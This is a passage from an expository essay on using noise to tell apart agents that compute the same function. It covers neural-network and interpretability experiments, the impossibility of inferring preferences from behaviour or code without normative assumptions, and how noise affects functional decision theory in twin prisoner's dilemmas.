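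A more basic problem is that a disturbed agent no longer computes the original function. In the doubling example, the average output is still 14. But suppose two programs compute x², one by reading x twice and multiplying the readings, the other by reading x once and multiplying the stored value by itself. With errors of variance 1 and x = 7, the first program's output still averages 49, but the second's averages 50. Errors can also trigger steps that would otherwise never run, such as a routine that takes over when two readings disagree, and the observer then learns about a part of the agent that plays no role in its ordinary behaviour.

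The effect of an injected error can depend heavily on the type of error. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, but replacing their values with the ones they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. The neurons' values typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, around a magnitude of 2.53, so setting them to zero changed them by about 20 times their usual variation. The model's preference for the right answer depended on the neurons having roughly their normal values, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

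### Is injected noise just another input?

Someone who cares only about behaviour can object that injected noise reveals nothing beyond behaviour. Each error is a number that enters the program, so we can count it as an input. The adding program then computes 2x + e₁ + e₂, and the doubling program computes 2x + 2e. These are different functions that agree when all the errors are zero, which is the only case the original comparison covered. On this view, the experiment tested the programs on more inputs and found some on which they differ, as the sedative did with the imaginary buyers.

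The objection is correct, within limits. Someone who makes it can still hold that agents with the same function are the same agent, as long as the function covers every disturbance that matters. This is sensible when the errors also occur in ordinary use. If memory faults sometimes corrupt a reading of x, the two programs' answers will be wrong by different amounts, and a user has reason to care about that even if they don't care how the programs work.

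But the defender also has to concede that the adding program's longer list of inputs already describes its algorithm, since we can't write the list without knowing that the program reads x twice. By contrast, anyone can add output noise, such as an error in a finished answer or a flipped act in a game, without knowing how the agent arrived at that answer or act. The list can also keep growing. If it includes every possible error at every step, almost any difference in steps becomes a difference in function, and "same function" comes close to meaning "same algorithm".

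*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. Many different internal representations count as equivalent if two networks only have to give the same outputs in ordinary use, but fewer do if the networks must also respond the same way when someone intervenes on them.

The remaining disagreement is about which disturbances to count. If a program runs on reliable hardware and nobody will modify it, there may be no reason to count any, and its users can ignore the difference between x + x and 2x. The difference matters more for an agent that will be damaged or trained further, because damage and training will change its inner steps.

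### Networks with matching outputs

Neural networks are convenient for these experiments because researchers can change the strength, or weight, of any connection. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output might multiply its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. It doubles its input both when a = 1 and b = 2 and when a = 10 and b = 0.2. If the input is 1 and has an error of variance 0.01, the output variance is 0.04 in both versions. If each weight has an error of that variance instead, the output variance is about 0.05 in the first version and 1.0 in the second.

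*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a general version of this result for networks with two layers of weights whose units only add and multiply. Noise in the input raises the average error by an amount that depends only on the function the network computes, while the increase from noise in the weights depends on how the network splits that function between its layers. Rotating all the hidden values together and reversing the rotation in the next layer can change how every hidden unit behaves, but it doesn't change the average error under either kind of noise.

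They also tested networks that can compute more complicated functions. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rewrote them in four ways. The first three rewrites leave the output unchanged for every input, while the fourth is only guaranteed to do so for the training images. The table compares how the original and rewritten networks performed under noise.

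| How they rewrote the network | Noise in the input | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied the weights into a unit and divided the weights out of it by the same number | About the same | Worse |
| Added units with no influence on the output | About the same | Worse |
| Duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights | About the same | Worse, but less so |
| Changed weights that act only on pixel patterns absent from the training images | Worse | About the same |

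The added units did harm because noise gave them outgoing weights, so their irrelevant activity began to reach the output. Duplicated units held up better because the errors in the two copies partly averaged out. In the last row, the input noise gave the network patterns it had never seen in training, so it exposed an ordinary difference in function. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that two networks that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on unusual ones. An observer should rule out such a disagreement before concluding that two networks compute the same function in different ways.

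Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every position. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from sets of random variations. The second had the same layout but random starting weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it to copy the first network's picture with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

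They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, many weights had a recognisable effect, such as making the mouth taller or shorter, and the skull usually stayed symmetrical. One weight made the skull appear to wink. In the trained network, almost every change distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. It appears that the Picbreeder network computes most of the left and right sides together, while the trained network computes them separately.

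Kumar and colleagues also varied groups of weights together in random directions, to test whether the trained network is just as orderly but spreads each feature over many weights. The difference remained. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. In the Picbreeder apple, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. The evidence is limited to three pictures, and the researchers judged the distortions by eye. The trained networks also match their targets very closely but not exactly.

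These experiments show that networks differ inside, but not which algorithm each one runs. Even by deliberately changing intermediate values in a network that computes XOR, Méloux and colleagues could not rule out either of two algorithms, which between them matched the network perfectly in 159 ways. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR without the rest, and each part had on average 536 possible readings as a sequence of logic gates. They repeated the search on many other small networks, and none had only one such reading.

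Conversely, parts that look different may do the same thing. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that can reproduce some behaviour without the rest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They varied only how common the words were. Rare and common words produced circuits with different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word generally worked for the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance. As a check on their tests, they trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

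Yavuz found similar overlap among individual neurons. Three language models answered two-step riddles, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about the hero usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", or the equivalent in other riddles. Copying 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the selected neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Two observers could therefore disturb different neurons, get the same result, and wrongly conclude that they had found different algorithms.

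### Noise inside human computation

Psychologists can rarely add a chosen error to one step of a person's reasoning, so they mostly study the noise already there and change the task to find where it enters. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, in *Noise in Cognition*, distinguish sensory noise, which arises before the main computation, from computational noise within it and response noise after it. They conclude that much of the noise in human judgement is computational.

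Some of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. When two gambles have similar average payoffs, people reverse about a quarter of their choices the second time they see the same pair. They are much more consistent when one gamble is plainly better. For example, one gamble might offer a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, while the other offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The average payoffs differ by only £1, but people are inconsistent in just 2% to 5% of such choices.

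If people pressed the wrong button at a fixed rate, they would be equally inconsistent in both cases. Random errors in the final value of each gamble would also cause many reversals here, because the values are so close. Sanborn and colleagues prefer the explanation that people weigh money against risk differently from one choice to the next. Any reasonable weighting favours the first gamble, so the variation has no effect on this choice. Alternatively, people may notice that one gamble is better and skip the calculation.

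Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Drugowitsch and colleagues tested more directly where the noise arises. People saw a series of tilted patterns and combined them to decide which of several categories was correct. The researchers varied the number of patterns and categories. Computational noise enters after every pattern and builds up, while response noise enters only once, at the end. If each pattern adds an error of variance 1 and the response adds another, the total variance is 3 after two patterns and 9 after eight. Sensory noise also builds up, but an error in seeing one pattern affects the evidence for all the categories together, while computational noise affects each category separately.

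People also saw the same series more than once, without changing how they did the task. A fixed but faulty rule leads to the same mistakes each time, whereas random errors vary. The researchers attributed two-thirds of the noise in people's choices to randomness in combining the evidence. A later study of visual search found a similar amount of computational noise when people could look for as long as they liked, and a larger share of sensory noise when time was short.

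The earlier estimate of 50 runs is also too optimistic for people, because it assumed independent, bell-shaped errors. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, up to 1,000 times. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but very large ones were more common than a bell curve predicts, and the intervals were correlated over long stretches. Fifty trials with one person therefore measure the spread less precisely than fifty independent runs of a program.

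Sanborn and colleagues suggest that much of this noise comes from the way the brain approximates answers. Many judgements would take impossibly long to calculate exactly, so the brain may instead draw random samples of possible answers, each close to the last. This process can produce the long correlations and, in some versions, the occasional large jumps. If this is correct, the randomness is part of the algorithm, and a researcher who averages it away as error will miss one of the algorithm's steps.

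## What has to be assumed before the inside of an algorithm reveals a preference

An observer can follow noise through an algorithm to learn which steps it affects and how far it moves the output. To call that effect a mistake, the observer also has to know what the agent wants. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone cannot determine this, and their proof still holds when the observer can read the whole algorithm. The observer therefore needs a normative assumption, which specifies what counts as a preference or a bias and which no observation can supply.

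### Any reward fits any behaviour

In the model behind the proof, an agent is in one of several states and chooses an action. Its policy lists the action it takes in each state. A reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent if the planner, given that reward function, produces the agent's policy.

The no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores its reward function and always returns that policy, which proves the theorem. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

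More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit for records of past behaviour. If a person would leave the same records whether they preferred tea or coffee, a method that answers "tea" 70% of the time is wrong 70% of the time when the person prefers coffee. Every method that relies on the records is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however long the records are.

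A shopper buys tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends. The table shows four explanations that fit this behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three degenerate because they fit any policy. The last is closer to what a person might say about the shopper.

| Explanation | Weekday rewards | Weekend rewards | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends, whatever the rewards |
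| Greedy | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | The drink with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 | The drink with the lowest reward |
| Habit | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | The first drink on the shelf, which is tea, on weekdays; the highest reward at weekends |

The choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to help the shopper. A helper who accepts the greedy explanation will bring tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends. One who accepts the anti-greedy explanation will do the reverse, and one who accepts the habit explanation will bring coffee every day. Under the indifferent explanation, it makes no difference what the helper brings.

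The helper can't find a safe compromise either. If each drink's reward could be anything from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. A helper who always brings tea risks that full loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other method has a better worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

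### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, even though they look contrived.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Building a degenerate pair from the policy also takes little code. If it takes 200 bits, the degenerate pair is at most 1,000,200 bits long, which is within 300 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

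Mindermann and Armstrong expect any pair that matches human judgement to be longer, because it would have to specify each bias in detail, such as how far a random number moves a particular person's offer for wine and for chocolates. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. In one study Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If each extra bit halves the prior probability of an explanation, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely, and no observation can offset this because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since a proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, which nobody has.

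The case of reversed rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose every reward is negated, and the planner negates each reward it receives before doing anything else. The two changes cancel, so the policy stays the same. In the reversed version of the habit explanation, the shopper dislikes coffee, takes the first drink on the shelf on weekdays, and picks the drink they like less at weekends. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the explanation, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person who wants coffee from one who wants to avoid it.

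The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the habit explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is very long. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function, are short. A designer could escape the result by choosing a language that favours human-like explanations, but that would put the normative assumption into the language.

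Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The greedy pair looks slow because finding the best of 100 actions requires computing the agent's choice 100 times. But a penalty for slowness does not affect the indifferent planner, which computes that choice only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

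There is still a good case that simplicity favours separating goals from methods. When two hockey teams change ends, a description that stores each team's target separately from its tactics needs only new targets, while a list of moves has to be rewritten. This may help an observer find a part of the agent that works like a goal. But a description with both the target and the tactics reversed is just as short, so the observer cannot tell which net the team wants the puck to enter.

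The commenter Veedrac objected that the theorem compares abstract pairs, and that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly reversed competence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that having a preference is an interpretation that an observer adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world like being made of atoms. People naturally agree on how to interpret one another because they evolved to predict others by using their own minds as a model. An observer without this ability could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are perfectly rational.

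The reply is a good answer to the idea that better prediction will reveal the right explanation, since both descriptions fit the same body making the same movements. It is less convincing as a general claim about preferences, because the theorem shows only that behaviour and simplicity do not determine what a person wants. There may still be a fact about what the person wants, which other evidence could reveal.

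### The theorem applies to algorithms too

Armstrong pointed out that the theorem still holds when we also use the algorithm as evidence. A planner is a function from reward functions to policies, and many algorithms compute each planner. The proof can use any algorithm that ignores its reward function and returns the required policy.

An observer who has the agent's code faces a similar problem, because the code is not divided into a planner and a reward function. For the imaginary buyer, the observer could count the whole diagram as the planner and set the reward to zero. Tracing the random number would still show which module it enters, but calling its effect an error depends on the rule that a number counts as error if it has no bearing on the module's task, which is a normative assumption. Armstrong hoped that only light assumptions of this kind would be needed, but he was not satisfied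 with this rule, since the main reason for adopting it was that it gave the right answer in one case.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a poker example to show how much the code can reveal once we make such assumptions. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Of the 990 pairs of cards her opponent, Bob, could hold, only the other two tens would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

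She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She might call in either case, but we could tell her goal from the algorithm she uses. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Here the estimate is 989/990, so she calls to win. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. If his confidence lowers the estimate to 0.3, she calls to lose.

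This conclusion depends on the names in the code. Suppose the variable that the second algorithm labels as Alice's chance of winning holds Bob's chance instead. Someone who wants the money would then call when it is below 0.5. To check the label, an observer could show Bob's cards to Alice and see how the variable changes. If it rises when Bob's hand is weak, it probably tracks her chance. The observer still has to assume that she acts on the estimate to get what she wants, and does not reliably do the opposite.

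### Dividing and naming the modules

An observer with an unlabeled diagram must decide where each module begins and ends and what to call it. A cautious approach is to assume only how beliefs, preferences and the action selector connect. This rules out divisions with the wrong connections, but the observer could still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences".

It also allows the observer to reduce beliefs and preferences to wires that only pass observations along, and to count the rest of the agent as the action selector. All the connections are correct, but the result is the indifferent planner again. This division is even simpler than a sensible one because the observer does not have to specify any boundaries inside the agent. If the observer instead assigns nearly everything to preferences and leaves only a tiny action selector, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy planner.

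More assumptions narrow the options. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so the observer can show the agent something new and measure how much each module changes. If one module changes by 5 bits and the other by 0.01 bits, the slower one is more likely to hold preferences. This rule can fail, because a belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is more stable than an appetite for lunch. The observer can also assume that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that sudden changes in what people want often accompany a personal crisis. The observer has to supply such assumptions because the diagram does not contain them, though most people know these things about one another.

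It is unclear how many of these assumptions an observer would need. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as that anchoring in a particular experiment is a bias, are enough for an algorithm to learn the general difference between preferences, beliefs and biases. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to be enough. Anchoring, hindsight bias and racial bias may have so little in common that some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble one another. We could test this by giving the algorithm some labelled cases and checking whether it matches people's judgments on other cases where they agree.

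Comparing what people do with what they approve of might reduce the number of labels. For example, people are often more impatient in their actions than in the choices they endorse. If their preferences are the same in both settings, the difference must come from bias. But treating the preferences as the same is another normative assumption, and the comparison will miss any bias that affects actions and approval equally.

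### Preferences that are not part of the algorithm

All of this assumes that an agent's preferences are a particular part of the agent. They might instead be something observers calculate from many parts at once. A robot might have internal settings of 3 and 5, and we might find it useful to call the difference, 2, the strength of its preference for tea, even though its program never computes that difference. A second program could compute the 2, immediately delete it, and otherwise behave exactly like the first. It would be odd if only the second robot had a preference for tea, so finding or failing to find a matching module does not show whether an agent has that preference.

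*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measurement of an agent's behaviour or internal states can objectively establish its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states. A goal can also depend on the agent's surroundings. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese but represent it only as something yellow, so an observer could not tell from the mouse's internal states alone that its goal is cheese.

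They also tried to detect goals in up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. A second program, given the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. This is weak evidence that the goals were absent, because very different weights can compute the same function, and a better method might have found what the networks had in common. A successful search would also have been ambiguous. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that when researchers train a probe to find an agent's model of the world, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or both.

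### When noise may itself be the preference

Aronowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*. Suppose a diner orders from the same menu many times, choosing noodles 70% of the time and eggplant 30%, and a model explains this by random sampling inside the diner's head. On the structural reading, the diner has a fixed preference for noodles but only noisy access to it, so the eggplant orders do not reflect that preference. On the dispositional reading, the preference is the tendency to sample in this way, and every order reflects it. Both readings use the same equations and predict the same choices.

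Aronowitz considers a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to spicy Xi'an noodles, then notices that the menu also has blander Lanzhou noodles and switches to the Xi'an noodles. This appears to break a standard rule of rational choice, that adding a third option should not reverse the order of the first two. The structural and dispositional readings differ on how the diner is rational. On the structural reading, the underlying order never changed, and seeing a similar but worse dish gave the diner a hint about how much they valued the Xi'an noodles. On the dispositional reading, no fixed order lies behind the choices, so the diner does not satisfy the rule, but their choices always match their preferences.

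Aronowitz finds no evidence that would clearly decide between these readings. Theories of ideal rationality only cover which choices an agent should make in each situation, so we can't use them to identify which internal part is the preference. A brain scan would help only if we already knew what a stored preference looks like. A device can also sample from a distribution without storing it. For example, balls falling through a board of evenly spaced pegs form a bell curve at the bottom, though nothing in the board represents that curve.

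Simplicity helps in extreme cases. A fixed preference order explains the behavior of someone who almost always makes the same choice, but if their choices are very erratic, a hidden order that they can barely consult explains little. People seem to fall in between. Aronowitz leaves open whether the problem can be solved, but expects a solution to need new constraints that are partly normative. So even an observer who has found the exact step where an algorithm's randomness arises may be unable to tell whether the randomness distorts the preference or is part of it.

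### Letting the agent's own model decide

Armstrong proposed using the agent's model of itself as the justification. Suppose the imaginary buyer values an object at $30 and expects to offer $30 in a later sale, but then hears the number 90 during the sale and offers $45. The buyer's self-model did not account for the number's influence. Armstrong suggested that in such a case we could treat the self-model as the correct account of what the buyer values and dismiss the extra $15 as bias.

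The buyer's self-model predicts their behavior incorrectly, so an omission from it might only show ignorance. Someone who has never noticed how much they enjoy friendly service would also leave it out of their self-model. Armstrong therefore added a second test, in which the buyer can choose beforehand not to hear the number. The buyer blocks the number if they know about its effect, and otherwise hears it. Blocking is better evidence of bias than the omission, because it shows that the buyer understands the effect and opposes it.

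To apply the proposal, an observer would find the part of the agent that predicts its own behaviour, check which influences that part leaves out, tell the agent about them, and see which ones the agent then tries to block. Armstrong considered this more principled than the rule about modules, because the agent itself distinguishes its values from its biases. But giving the agent the authority to do so is still a normative assumption. An observer who rejects that assumption can describe the same buyer as someone who enjoys both naming nearby numbers and blocking them.

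People who change their minds are a harder problem. A commenter described a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether the drug gives them what they really want, although its effects stay the same. They may do so after introspecting, reading an argument, or seeing a brain scan. The self-model would classify the same craving as a preference one month and a bias the next.

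Such changes also happen in experiments. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants reversed their earlier judgement. Mindermann and Armstrong also cite a study in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If the verdict changes when an observer asks again later, or in a different order, the self-model does not give a single answer.

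The commenter suggested using the view a person would reach after thinking for a long time, but acknowledged that the person might never settle on one. Armstrong replied that whether some drives are values or biases is indeterminate in principle, but that we can often judge well in practice. This is reasonable for anchoring on random numbers, where people's judgements are stable and mostly agree. For the philosopher, an observer would have to choose which month's self-model to trust, and the proposal gives no reason to prefer any of them.

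### Later work that limits the planner

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually avoid the theorem by assuming what kind of planner the agent has. Even if they know the planner exactly, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving doesn't change the best behaviour. For an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a bonus of 9 for entering a shop and a penalty of 10 for leaving on the next step cancel out, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward. If the planner is unknown, researchers can't determine the agent's preferences however many environments they watch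 it in.

If we assume how an agent's noise depends on its values, we can infer the strength of its preferences as well as their direction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well. If we assume only that its average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, we can recover its favourite action in each state but nothing general about how it ranks the others. We can learn more if we assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the action's value. An agent that chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% must then value tea about 1 unit more, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. But if we assume the probability is proportional to e raised to minus the value, so that better actions are less likely, the same choices imply that it values tea about 1 unit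 less.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and errors together from how language models played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Their model assumes that a player cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also allows for specific departures from ideal play, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action, or occasionally choosing without regard to value. It predicted choices in new situations better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and fitting it to one game helped to predict choices in the others.

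Good prediction alone would not show that the inferred preferences were right, because a reversed pair would predict equally well. But Abels and colleagues had a partial check that researchers rarely have with people. They had instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly matched those instructions, with differences between models and games. This supports their assumptions for these players, if we accept that a model told to care about the environment cares about it when it plays.

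Assumptions about beliefs can also help us infer a preference. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) considers a man who reaches for a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If we already have some idea of how common each desire and each mistake is, we can calculate which explanation is more likely. Suppose 10% of shoppers want anchovies and always take the right can, while 60% want tuna and 5% of those take the anchovies by mistake. Of the shoppers in these groups who reach for anchovies, 10 in 13 want them. But this calculation requires knowing how many people want anchovies, and we can't infer that from purchases without assuming how often people buy what they want.

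*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the whole strategy already takes a position on what people's values are, by assuming that they have the form of a reward function and using data only to fill in the numbers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects that position, treating preferences as a product of social learning instead of the original cause of behaviour. If that is correct, examining the imaginary buyer's modules cannot settle whether anchoring is a mistake, because part of what makes it a mistake is that other people treat it as one.

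## How noise changes the choice between two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In the twin dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, a prisoner receives $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if the prisoner defects. The case for cooperating therefore depends on whether the twin's choice is linked to the prisoner's own. Random mistakes weaken that link. How much they weaken it depends on the prisoner's decision theory and on whether the mistakes happen before or after the prisoner settles on an answer.

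### How one function ties agents together

An agent that follows functional decision theory needs a diagram of the world, with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. One item is the output of the agent's own decision function in its current situation. To evaluate cooperating, the agent sets this output to "cooperate", follows the arrows, and updates only what they lead to. In the twin dilemma, arrows run from the function to both prisoners' acts, so both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it sets the output to "defect", both defect and it gets $1,000. A causal agent uses the same procedure but starts by changing only its own physical act, which has no arrow to the twin's.

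Resemblance alone does not justify an arrow. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. An arrow also doesn't require a shared history, because the logical dependence between two working calculators would hold even if humans built one and aliens built the other.

The agent needs the diagram before it can start. Researchers can infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no method for inferring logical arrows, and consider this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

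The gap matters when the twins' decisions are not perfectly correlated. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. If one agent's function returns "cooperate", that agent cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. This calculation is right if both agents run the same function and the other fails to act on its output one time in five. But an 80% correlation could also arise only because the agents grew up in the same town. In that case, the theory should treat it like the correlation between smoking and cancer in the lesion example, and recommend defecting.

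### When two computations count as one

Agents with different designs can still be certain to agree. A commenter on a 2026 critique of the theory imagined two prisoners whose programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Translating between these languages provably never changes what a program does, so each prisoner can deduce that if its own program cooperates, the other's does too. The same reasoning works whenever such a proof is available.

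Two agents that give the same answer to 99 problems out of 100 are a harder case, because strictly speaking they compute different functions. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing the output of a person's function would also change the output of their brother's function, or of an almost exact copy's. Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is no fact about what one mathematical function would return if another returned an output it cannot produce. Functional decision theory can't just use the probability that the two agents agree either, because it would then count every correlation, as evidential decision theory does.

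*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply from July 2026, requires the agents to match only on the part of the function that matters for the decision. For example, two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike only to a very low offer. An agent looks for such a match, tries to find inputs on which the two processes differ, and estimates the probability m that the match is real. If the match is real, the other agent's choice follows the first agent's; otherwise, the other agent does what it would have done anyway.

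In the twin dilemma, cooperating then costs $1,000 and raises the probability that the twin cooperates by m, which is worth $1,000,000 × m. The agent should therefore cooperate if m is above 0.001. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that they and their brother decide by the same reasoning can expect to gain $9,000 on average by cooperating. But this does not answer a critic who thinks there is no fact about whether the two reason the same way.

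In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nothing in two machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm. He gives the example of a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign whenever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different ones if it means "negative". A single physical process may also count as running many algorithms at once. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might run the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

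*Pragmatic FDT* argues that the calculators match once we relabel their outputs, and that this is all an agent needs. Suppose a prisoner's counterpart always does the opposite of what the prisoner does. The two match after relabelling, so cooperating would earn the prisoner nothing and defecting would earn $1,001,000. The prisoner needs to know which of the counterpart's acts goes with each of its own, but not whether the two are "really" the same. An agent should count only matches that it can find, check and use, and nobody has found one in the economy.

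This rule is sensible in practice, but it makes the right choice depend on how good an agent is at finding matches, as its author accepts. MacAskill, however, was asking for an observer-independent account of when two processes run the same algorithm. Abram Demski, who works on the same family of theories, replied that the indeterminacy is not unique to functional decision theory. Evidential decision theory, for example, has serious problems with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions.

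A more formal approach measures similarity by compression. If two programs each take 1,000,000 bits to write, but both can be written together in 1,000,100 bits, they have almost everything in common. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the similarity of agents this way and proves that a standard prior based on program length always gives some weight to worlds in which an agent and its surroundings are similar. The amount of weight depends on the programming language, so someone still has to choose how to describe the agents.

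MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change can reverse the theory's recommendation. In Newcomb's problem, we could start with a lesion that fills the box, replace it with a simple agent that checks for the lesion, and make that agent gradually more sophisticated until it simulates the person choosing. At some point the recommendation would switch from taking two boxes to taking one. A switch is not strange in itself, because any theory that compares expected values has switching points. In the twin dilemma, for example, the gain from cooperating is $1,000,000 × m − $1,000, which rises smoothly through zero at m = 0.001. But this answers the objection only if m measures the agent's uncertainty. If two processes either share a computation or don't, some tiny change must still take them from not sharing one to sharing one.

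### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

If the prisoners' function returns "defect", supposing that it returns "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 rather than 7336. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood. The supposition would therefore imply both that the twin cooperates and that the twin defects.

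Such a supposition also makes probabilities difficult to assign, because the agent has to treat it as true while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that it is false. The agent also has to decide how far the change extends. If the function's answers to other problems change too, the agent might cooperate here because of an advantage it would gain in a completely different situation.

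Schwarz gives an example of how tying together every instance of a function can go wrong. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So the theory advises him to have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that.

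Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates, which is at least possible. Kocurek (2024) develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although Kocurek favours causal theory. "The agent's decision function" can mean either the particular function that the agent runs or whichever function it runs. Similarly, if 7 won a lottery, the winning number could have been 8, even though 7 could not have been 8. On the second reading, an agent can ask, without supposing anything impossible, what would happen if its function returned "cooperate".

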